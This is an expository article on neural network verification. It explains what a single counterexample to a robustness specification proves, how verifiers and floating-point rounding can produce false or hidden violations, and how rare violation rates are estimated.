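# What one counterexample to a robustness specification shows, and what it leaves unknown about danger

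## What does a robustness specification claim, and what does one counterexample prove?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples until its answers are mostly right. Testing shows how the network does on the inputs they tried. For a network that reads road signs or advises an aircraft, they may want a guarantee for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. Computer scientists write such a guarantee as a robustness specification, a claim that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Neural network verification is the field that tries to prove or refute these claims. An input in the set whose output breaks the condition is called a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim.

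A counterexample refutes the claim "this never happens". It doesn't show how often the thing happens, what harm it does or whether anyone could cause it on purpose, so people go too far when they take it as proof that the network is dangerous. Others dismiss the counterexample because nobody has shown any danger. That is also a mistake, because any argument for safety that relied on "never" has lost that premise, and there may still be a danger that nobody has shown.

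*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes ten specifications for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft approaches. It says in passing that violations "correspond to events causing collisions", which overstates what a violation shows. Each specification constrains the network's output at one moment, and whether the two aircraft then collide depends on the advice that follows and on how both of them fly. The paper's main argument points the other way. It rightly objects that, once a counterexample exists, verification's yes-or-no answer gives no idea of how robust the network is.

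### Norm balls and reachability

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image. The classifier computes a score for each class, and its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score.

Now fix one input x and a distance ε. All the inputs no further than ε from x form a norm ball around x ("norm" is the mathematical word for a measure of length). Verification researchers often use the L∞ norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest change in any single value, so that the "ball" is really a box. In one benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ε is 2/255 for small colour photographs: each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most two steps. The norm-ball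 specification is then

for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, write the claim this way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, also require that every x′ in the ball gets the correct class. A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" satisfies the formula above for every x and every ε, but it fails this stronger requirement when the correct class is something else.

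A reachability specification has a set of allowed starting inputs or states, instead of a central image, and a set of forbidden outputs or states. It claims that nothing in the first set leads to anything in the second. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives an example in which the input condition describes an autonomous agent close to an obstacle, and the output condition describes the action that would make it collide. The ACAS Xu specifications also have this form. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and outputs five numbers that score the possible turns. The turn with the lowest score becomes the advice.

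The norm-ball claim is a reachability claim about a small set. The allowed inputs are the points in the ball, and the forbidden outputs are those where another class has the highest score. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) makes this connection and adds that claims comparing several runs of a network, such as robustness around all inputs at once, need a more expressive form.

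### From "for every" to "there is"

To deny that something holds for every x′ is to assert that it fails for at least one. The norm-ball claim contains a hidden "if": if x′ lies within ε of x, then f(x′) = f(x). An "if … then" fails only where the first part is true and the second false, so the negation is

there is an x′ within ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A misclassified image refutes the claim only if it lies in the ball. A counterexample at distance r from x refutes the claim for every ε of r or more around x, but leaves it open for every smaller ε. It usually gives no information about the ball around a different photograph.

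A verifier is a program that checks a specification by searching for an x′ that satisfies its negation. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) describes the two possible results. "SAT", for satisfiable, means that the verifier found such an input and returns it as a counterexample, so the specification is false. "UNSAT", for unsatisfiable, means that no such input exists, so the specification holds.

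In practice a verifier may also run out of time. The benchmark with ε = 2/255 shows all three outcomes. One of its networks, trained specially for provable robustness, classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. The verifier proved the specification for 66.04% of the images and reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.58%. By subtraction, the network classifies about 11% of the images correctly even though they have a counterexample close by.

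Confirming a violation takes one run of the network. Anyone who receives x′ can check that it lies in the set, compute f(x′) and look at the result. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found x′ or whether the verifier has bugs. Running the network can't confirm the absence of violations in the same way, because an acceptable output clears only the input that was run, which is why Vorobyov and Ilyushin call testing insufficient where errors are intolerable. If an image has 3,072 colour values and each may move up or down by up to two steps, the set holds up to about 10^2147 images. That is too many to run, so showing that none of them fails takes an argument that covers the whole set together.

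*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy network on which such an argument fits in a few lines. The network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and replaces any negative result with zero. The second multiplies that value by −2 and again replaces a negative result with zero, which gives the output y. The question is whether y can fall between 0.25 and 0.5. Running the network on (2, 1) gives y = 0, which answers the question only for that input. A general argument covers all of the infinitely many inputs without running any of them. The first neuron never produces a negative number, so −2 times its value is never positive, and y is always zero.

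Real networks seldom simplify like that. A verifier typically splits the problem into cases by which neurons are active and which output zero, and 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations. Good tools rule out most of these early, but many remain. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, had a verifier write out its UNSAT proofs for ACAS Xu so that a separate program could check them. The proofs averaged about 302,000 entries and took 66 seconds to check. Removing unneeded steps reduced those averages to about 53,000 entries and 8 seconds. The averages cover only the queries that every version of the tool solved; the unimproved version ran out of memory on 57 of 180.

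In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in earlier proofs that the reachability question is NP-complete, which means roughly that a solution is quick to check but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. The question stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that whenever a violating input exists, there is one short enough to write down and check efficiently. When no violating input exists, there is no known way to prove it that is always short.

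The rules of the annual competition for verifiers reflect the same asymmetry. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must submit its counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. A tool that reports UNSAT submits no proof, though Ladner and colleagues list checkable UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal.

### A worked example in the corner of a cube

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, so that the inputs fill the unit cube of dimension d. A single neuron adds up the coordinates, subtracts d − 0.1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The specification is that the output is zero for every input in the cube. An input violates it when its coordinates sum to more than d − 0.1.

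It is false in every dimension. The point (1, …, 1) has coordinates that sum to d, and the output there is 0.1.

If we measure each coordinate down from its maximum of 1, writing uᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, an input violates the rule when u₁ + … + u_d is less than 0.1. For d = 2, these inputs form a right triangle in the corner of a square, with two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.1²/2. For d = 3, they form a pyramid in the corner of the cube, with volume 0.1³/6. In general, the volume is 0.1^d / d!, which is also the share of the cube that violates the rule, because the cube has volume 1.

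| Dimension d | Violating share of the cube | Average number of random draws to hit it once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 3 | 0.017% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^-8 | 12 million |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^-17 | 3.6 × 10^16 |

A verifier returns SAT for every row of this table, and could return the same counterexample pattern each time, even though the share of violating inputs falls by a factor of about 180 trillion from top to bottom. In the ten-dimensional case, testing a billion random inputs per second would take about 420 days, on average, to find the first violation, although anyone who looks at the formula can find one immediately. Images have far more than ten dimensions. A long run of clean random tests is therefore weak evidence that no counterexample exists.

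The table assumes that every point of the cube is equally likely, but nothing in the specification supports that assumption. Suppose the ten numbers come from light sensors that read 1 whenever the sun is on them. Then (1, …, 1) may be one of the most common inputs, and the network violates the specification whenever the sun is on all ten sensors. The violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution violates the specification. One counterexample doesn't determine this rate, which has to be estimated separately for a real network. If the inputs in use never come near that corner, the rate is zero even though the specification is false.

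### The specification as a proxy

The specification is a proxy for safety in use. Nobody can write "safe in use" as a condition on a list of numbers, so engineers write a condition that they can state exactly and a verifier can check, and hope that it corresponds to safety. The competition's own benchmarks show how loose that correspondence can be.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Any working robot moves its camera further than that, so a proof covers very little of what the robot will see. The specification also allows too many images. For each pixel, it takes the lowest and highest values that occur during the movement, then permits every combination of those values across the image. Most of these combinations are pictures that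 no camera position would produce. A verifier may return one of them as its counterexample, and the organisers would be right to accept it.

Language raises the same difficulty. In the safeNLP benchmark, one network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's proposers reworded each sentence in ways meant to keep the meaning, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The specification covers every point in the box, but only a handful of those points came from sentences, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a person could type.

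An extreme case is the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes random logic puzzles as networks. Half of the 100 puzzles have a solution, so half of the specifications have a counterexample by construction. These counterexamples are valid and useful for catching bugs in verifiers, but there is no system for them to endanger.

A proxy can also vary widely among networks with nearly the same accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten networks on images of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, and the accuracies then had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For 100 images per network, they used a verifier to try to prove the norm-ball claim with ε = 0.007. It succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The sample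 of networks is small, and the verifier may have reached its five-minute limit on some images, so the images without a proof can't all be counted as counterexamples. Even so, a buyer could have learned almost nothing from test accuracy about which network satisfied more of its specifications, and neither test accuracy nor the share of images proved measures harm.

### Five questions between a counterexample and danger

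Suppose a verifier checks a self-driving car's sign classifier and finds a picture of a stop sign, changed by no more than ε, that the classifier labels as a speed limit sign. This picture proves that the specification is false, but five more questions must be answered before anyone can draw a conclusion about danger.

1. Is the output really wrong? The label changed, but the condition in the specification may itself be mistaken for this picture, or the violation may come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

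2. How often does the failure occur? This needs a distribution of the pictures that the car's camera will take, and the verifier did not use one.

3. Does it reach the whole system? A wrong label is a component-level error. The car sees the sign in many frames as it approaches, and it may have a map as well. Driving past the stop line would be a system-level failure. The competition checks single outputs, which is open-loop analysis. Closed-loop analysis follows the repeated outputs and the motion that they cause.

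4. How severe is it? The same missed stop can mean an empty junction or a crossing full of people.

5. Can someone exploit it? The answer depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to do. Altering individual pixel values inside the car's computer is a different undertaking from putting a sticker on a sign.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. A frequent failure may be harmless because the rest of the system compensates for it, and a severe one may be impossible for any attacker to trigger. Rarity is an especially poor guide to exploitability. In the ten-dimensional cube, a random input violates the rule about once in 3.6 × 10^16 draws, so if inputs really do arrive at random, a violation will practically never happen by accident. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can violate the rule on the first attempt by sending (1,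 …, 1).

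## Can a counterexample be a correct answer or a computing artefact?

Suppose a thermometer labels any reading of 38.0 °C or more "fever" and anything lower "no fever", which is exactly the rule its users want. For a reading of 37.95 and an ε of 0.1, the norm ball runs from 37.85 to 38.05. It contains 38.02, which the thermometer labels "fever", so 38.02 is a counterexample to the specification around 37.95. But both labels are correct. To satisfy the specification, the thermometer would have to give both readings the same label, and one of them would then be wrong.

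The same thing happens wherever two inputs with different true labels lie within ε of each other. The norm-ball specification requires the same answer throughout the ball, so engineers who use it assume that changes smaller than ε don't affect the true label, and this assumption is sometimes false.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Some violations are unavoidable. Suppose a classifier gives label A to one input and label B to another, and every point on the straight line between them is also a possible input. If we divide the line into segments shorter than ε, at least one segment must have endpoints with different labels. Those endpoints are less than ε apart, so the classifier isn't robust at either of them. This holds for any positive ε, so the classifier can avoid such violations only by giving every input the same label.

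However, the argument depends on temperatures being able to fall anywhere along a continuous line. If they were always below 37 or above 39, the thermometer would be robust at every reading that occurs, for any ε up to 1.

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) use this impossibility to attack much of the work on robustness. Their example is a classifier with a single input, fitted by standard software to five labelled points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The fitted classifier switches class at about 0.6946. All five points pass a robustness check if ε is below 0.0054, but the switching point itself fails for every ε, however small. The annual competition for verifiers checks robustness around images sampled from existing datasets, which is like checking the five points but not the switching point. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude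 that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and that competition results showing a network to be robust must be wrong.

The impossibility is real, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. The paper defines local robustness at a particular point, and its conclusion leaves that point out. An UNSAT result concerns one ball. The competition's unit is an "instance", which Ladner and colleagues define as a network, a specification and a time limit, for example a digit classifier with one image and one ε. In the five-point example, the ball of radius 0.005 around 0.7 runs from 0.695 to 0.705, and every point in it gets class 1. A verifier that reports UNSAT for this ball is correct, and remains correct after someone shows that 0.6946, which is outside the ball, fails.

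The criticism applies to anyone who assumes that a high share of verified test images means a similarly high share of all inputs would be verified. Test images come from curated datasets, and users may supply inputs much closer to a decision boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva concede that their argument may not refute claims limited to a stated distribution of inputs. But they reply that someone has to estimate that distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that unlikely inputs can still occur.

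They also ran a solver on 13 binarized networks, a simplified kind of image classifier that is easier to analyse. The solver could choose both images freely, and for every network it found two images that differ in a single pixel and get different labels. It took less than six seconds for most networks and under three minutes for the slowest. But such a pair has to exist for any network that gives more than one label, because if you turn one image into another with a different label, one pixel at a time, the label must change at some step. A buyer therefore learns nothing about the network's quality from the pair. A counterexample close to a particular photograph is more informative, because a good network may have none there.

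Some designers let the classifier decline to answer. The thermometer could show "unclear" from 37.95 to 38.05, and then no "fever" reading would lie within 0.1 of a "no fever" reading. But some patients would get no answer.

### When the digit changes and the network's answer doesn't

Experiments can test whether true labels change inside the norm balls that researchers actually use. Two papers by largely the same team tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Each MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The team looked for "invariance" examples, which are images inside the ball that people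 read as a different digit although the network's answer stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so rounding barely reduces accuracy, and it removes most changes smaller than 0.5. This makes the classifier extremely robust by the norm-ball measure. But people can see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background. Someone can add such strokes to a 1 until people read it as a 4, and after rounding, the classifier still receives the same image as before.

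The team built its examples without using any network. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to look more like the match, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in one version and 0.4 in another. A third version was designed to change as few pixels as possible, and its successful examples changed about 26 on average. One author also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The team counted a label as changed when at least 70% agreed on a new digit.

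The table gives Tramèr and colleagues' results for the automatic versions. Except in the first row, the last two columns cover only images whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a classifier that another team designed to be robust.

| Change to the digit | People agreed on a new digit | Ordinary network matched people | Binary-ABS matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 47% |
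| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 8% |

Editing by hand worked better. At 0.4 per pixel it changed the label for 88% of the digits, and at 0.3 for 26%.

One network came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically generated examples of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and matched the people's labels 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically sound, but it guarantees a constant answer over balls in which the right answer varies. A network that changed its answer when the digit changed would have had more counterexamples and a lower robust accuracy, even though it was right more often.

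It is less certain that robust training causes the problem. In the 2020 results, every robust network did worse than the ordinary one. In the 2019 results, the ordinary network matched people on 54% of the few-pixel examples, within the robust networks' range of 27% to 58%, and on none of the examples at 0.3. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. The samples are also small, and one count is doubtful. For the few-pixel version, the 2019 paper gives 48 changed labels in its text and 55 in its table, and only 48 adds up to 100 with the other outcomes. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against changes of increasing size. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less.

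### Does a small ε avoid the problem?

Shrinking the radius mostly avoids counterexamples that are correct answers. If temperatures are spread evenly between 36 and 40 °C, 5% of readings are within 0.1 °C of a reading with the other label, but only 0.5% are within 0.01 °C. Similarly, for the digits, reducing the radius from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the success rate of hand editing from 88% to 26%.

For colour photographs, researchers use much smaller radii. The competition benchmark with ε = 2/255 also uses 1/255 and 8/255, the largest of which is about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite for label changes in photographs used larger radii. At 16/255, a pattern can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and at 25/255, changes reliably fooled people labelling small photographs. A counterexample within 2/255 of a clear photograph of a stop sign is very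 probably a mistake by the network.

Tramèr and colleagues object that choosing a small radius doesn't fully help, because even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the invariance examples. This is a fair criticism of the training, but those examples were built with changes of 0.3 or more, so the result doesn't show that a change within 0.1 can alter which digit an image shows. A counterexample within 0.1 is still most likely an error.

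No single ε suits every input. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that is safe for one digit may be too large for another. The choice of distance measure matters too. They replaced a tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry, which changed the image by 23.2 under the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A nearly invisible change to the same photograph measured 24.3, so any ε large enough to include it also includes the strawberry. An engineer can shrink ε to exclude the strawberry, but the proof then covers fewer harmless changes.

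### Violations that the network can't produce

Other false alarms come from the verifier. To check a whole set of inputs quickly, many verifiers compute a range for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can produce and perhaps some that it can't. This is called over-approximation.

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1. Two neurons each copy x, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. The specification is that the output stays below 0.5. A verifier that tracks the two neurons separately bounds each between 0 and 1, and so bounds the output between −1 and 1. These bounds allow an apparent violation with the first neuron at 1 and the second at 0. No x produces those values, so the counterexample is spurious. If the verifier cuts the input range into quarters, its bounds let the two neurons differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter. This proves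 that the output is below 0.5 everywhere.

Many tools tighten their estimates in stages. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a description of one of them, NNV, which first runs the network on sample inputs to look for an easy violation. If it finds none, it tries a rough over-approximation, then a tighter one, then an exact analysis where possible, until it has an answer or runs out of time. An over-approximation that contains no forbidden outputs proves the specification, but one that contains some leaves the question open, and a tool that stops there should report "unknown". That result shouldn't count as a failure of the network, because the tool hasn't found an input that violates the specification.

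Running the network on the reported input shows whether the counterexample is real. This check is worth doing even with good tools, because in the 2026 competition eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one result that was wrong or was missing its counterexample.

### Violations that depend on the computer

Running the network on the input does not always settle whether a counterexample is correct, because different computers can produce slightly different outputs from the same network and input. Neural networks commonly use numbers with about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In this format, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries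 add numbers in different orders. The effect on a classifier's scores is usually tiny, but it can change the label when two classes are almost tied.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to defeat a verifier. They trained small networks on MNIST digits and on colour photographs, and ran each one through five implementations of the same calculation, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics chips. For each image, they searched for the brightness at which the verifier's result changed, and kept a version just on the side of that threshold that the verifier classified as robust. Within the ball around that version, they found the image where the correct class led by the least. They then nudged its pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 each, and checked whether the label changed.

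They tried 32 images from each of the two datasets on all five implementations and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. Each implementation failed at least eight times. A fast but less precise method for graphics chips did worst, failing in 32 of its 64 cases. The verifier had declared all these balls free of counterexamples. The results show that the mathematical network can satisfy a specification that the running program violates. Because the experiment looked for images on the very edge, its failure rate doesn't mean that a quarter of all such proofs are false.

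In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues, who organised the verification competition, found that some submitted counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Adding the tolerance changed the scoring of 382 proofs reported by the tool SobolBox from correct to incorrect, and two other tools swapped places in the ranking.

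A tolerance also changes the question being answered. Suppose a specification forbids outputs of 0.5 or more and the network's highest possible output is 0.4999999, so the specification is true. If the organisers allow an error of one millionth, a tool can submit the input that gives 0.4999999 as a counterexample, and the rules would accept both a proof and a refutation of the same claim.

Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules for 2026. The submitted input must lie exactly in the allowed set, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on that input, on an ordinary processor, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported UNSAT. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full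 points, but its result doesn't count against other tools. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so the verdict on a very close case may depend on the software they chose.

To find out whether a counterexample is real for a particular car, an engineer needs to run the network with the car's own chip, software library and number format, on an image that the car can store. Verifiers usually treat colour values as continuous, so a candidate counterexample may contain a value such as 100.4 where the car stores only whole numbers. Rounding that value to 100 may remove the violation. If the violation remains on the car's own system after rounding, it is real for that car, even if no other computer reproduces it.

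The size of the violation also helps to distinguish a real counterexample from a rounding error. In the hardest case where the nudging succeeded, the correct class had started 0.00032 ahead, so rounding is unlikely to explain a wrong class that leads by several points in a similar network. But this rule of thumb assumes that nobody has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard show that a designer can multiply the scores by ten million, which makes a rounding error look like an ordinary lead. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) build networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A clean result on the engineer's workstation is therefore no evidence of how a network from an untrusted supplier will behave in the car.

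## How often does a failure occur if one is known to exist?

Suppose an engineer runs a counterexample on the car's own computer and confirms the violation. This doesn't show how often the car will meet an input that the network gets wrong. The network might fail on one picture in a hundred or one in a billion, and in both cases the nearest failure may be almost the same distance from the original picture.

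*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example with two points, A and B. The network classifies 99% of the ball around A correctly, but only 1% of the ball around B. Both balls contain a counterexample, so both points fail the norm-ball specification and a verifier returns SAT for both. Yet almost any random change to B causes an error, while it would take about 100 random changes to A, on average, to find one.

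### The violation rate as an integral

Webb and colleagues define the violation rate with two functions. The first, s(x), measures how badly the network does on an input x, and x violates the specification when s(x) is zero or more. For a classifier, s(x) is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, so it stays negative as long as the original class leads. The second function, p(x), is a probability distribution that describes which inputs are likely. If V(x) is 1 when s(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is

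I = ∫ V(x) p(x) dx.

The integral adds up the probability of all the violating inputs. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), and usually call 1 − I the "probabilistic robustness" of the network. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets it as a long-run frequency, the share of random changes to an image that would leave the label unchanged if someone kept drawing them forever.

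If a specification is true, its violation rate is zero for every distribution over the allowed inputs. But the rate can also be zero when the specification is false, even if every allowed input is possible. For example, if a thermometer gives the wrong label only at exactly 37.2 °C and temperatures vary continuously, the rate is zero although a counterexample exists. Webb and colleagues equate a rate of zero with a verified network when they introduce the measure, but they acknowledge this exception in their discussion.

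### How far away is the nearest error?

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) relate the error rate of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, to the distance to its nearest error. If the classifier labels a clean image x₀ correctly, every point beyond the boundary is an error, so the distance d from x₀ to the boundary is the distance to the nearest error.

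Now add random noise to each of the image's n colour values, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label. The classifier errs only if the noise carries the image across the boundary, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many colour values there are. The error rate is therefore the probability that it exceeds d:

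μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

With σ = 0.1, the formula puts the nearest error about 0.23 from x₀ at an error rate of 1 in 100, 0.48 at one in a million, and 0.60 at one in a billion. In the same L2 metric, a typical noisy image is about σ√n from x₀, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Even at one error in a billion, the nearest error is only about one-ninth as far from x₀ as a typical noisy image.

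A ball of radius 0.61 around x₀ therefore contains a counterexample for each of the three classifiers. A verifier would refute the specification for all of them, although their error rates differ by a factor of up to ten million. The distance from x₀ to the boundary changes so little because the tails of a normal distribution thin out very quickly, so moving the boundary slightly further away removes nearly all of the remaining failures.

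Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula also works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction for most images. The prediction was furthest off for a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

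The search can miss the true nearest error, so the measured distances may be too large. Distances for individual images can also differ greatly from the formula's prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

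### A failure rate limits the distance, but not the reverse

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this result to boundaries of any shape. Let E be the set of inputs a model gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a noisy version of x₀ lands in E. If μ is less than one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape gives a larger median distance at the same error rate.

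The theorem concerns the distance from the noisy images to the nearest error, not the distance from the clean image. A model could be right about everything within 5.7 of the clean image x₀ and wrong about everything beyond. In the CIFAR-10 example, a little over 1% of noisy images land beyond 5.7, so the model's error rate under this noise would be about 1%. Most noisy images are about 5.54 from x₀, so they have an error close by, as the theorem requires, even though x₀ has none within 5.7.

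The theorem shows that a nonzero error rate implies that there are errors near typical noisy images, but a nearby error doesn't imply a high error rate. Suppose a model errs only inside a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.1 from x₀. Its nearest error is 0.09 from x₀, which is closer than the nearest error of any of the three linear classifiers. But in 3,072 dimensions, the probability that noise lands in that ball is less than 10^-7000.

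Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also found that errors in trained networks can be rare and yet close to typical inputs. They used an artificial task in which every input has a known correct answer. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

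After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. This puts its error rate below about one in 7 million, with 95% confidence. The team then searched for errors along the surface of the inner sphere, starting from random points, so every point it tried was a valid input with the same correct answer. On average, the nearest error it found was 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

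The paper proves a limit for the spheres like the one for noise. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.27 for one in a billion. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

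One of those designs is simple enough to show where the errors come from. Its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and the network is perfect only if each of them lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, even though 325 of the 500 numbers were outside that range. For a typical input, the effects of the numbers that are too high and too low cancel out. If an input lies along the axis of a single out-of-range number, nothing cancels and the network misclassifies it. The network's estimated error rate is 10^-20 in the paper's text but 10^-11 in a caption, which also gives the count of out-of-range numbers as 394 instead of 325.

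For real images, the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error less tightly than it does for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains about 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had an average distance of only 1.3. So a network could in principle make about as many mistakes on ordinary digits and have its nearest errors much further away. The paper's claim that only a lower error rate can significantly improve robustness applies to the spheres.

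### Estimating rates that are too small to sample

The obvious way to estimate a violation rate is to draw random inputs and count the failures. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, do this for rotations, blurring and colour shifts, which a camera on a bumpy road is more likely to produce than separate changes to each pixel. Their guarantee builds on Hoeffding's inequality. With N independent samples, the measured rate is within

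√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, N has to be about 1.8 million. That is good enough for someone who can tolerate failures in 1% of cases, but it can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion. (Their tool uses a variant that keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough.)

Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones.

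1. Draw 10,000 inputs from p(x) and calculate s(x) for each. If violations are rare, all the values will probably be negative.

2. Sort the inputs by s(x) and set a threshold that the top 10% reach. The probability that a random input reaches this threshold is then about 0.1.

3. Discard the other 90%, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.

4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the allowed set or takes s(x) below the threshold. This spreads the copies out over the region above the threshold.

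5. Sort the new inputs, set a higher threshold and repeat until the threshold reaches zero. In the last round, count the share of inputs that violate the specification.

The estimated violation rate is the product of the shares from all the rounds. For example, if six rounds each keep 10% of their inputs, and 40% of the inputs in the last round are violations, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^-7. In the ten-dimensional cube, where random sampling takes 3.6 × 10^16 draws on average to find a violation, this method would need about 17 rounds.

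If a specification is true, the threshold never reaches zero, so the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure rate of zero. In one experiment they set this minimum at e^-250, or about 10^-109.

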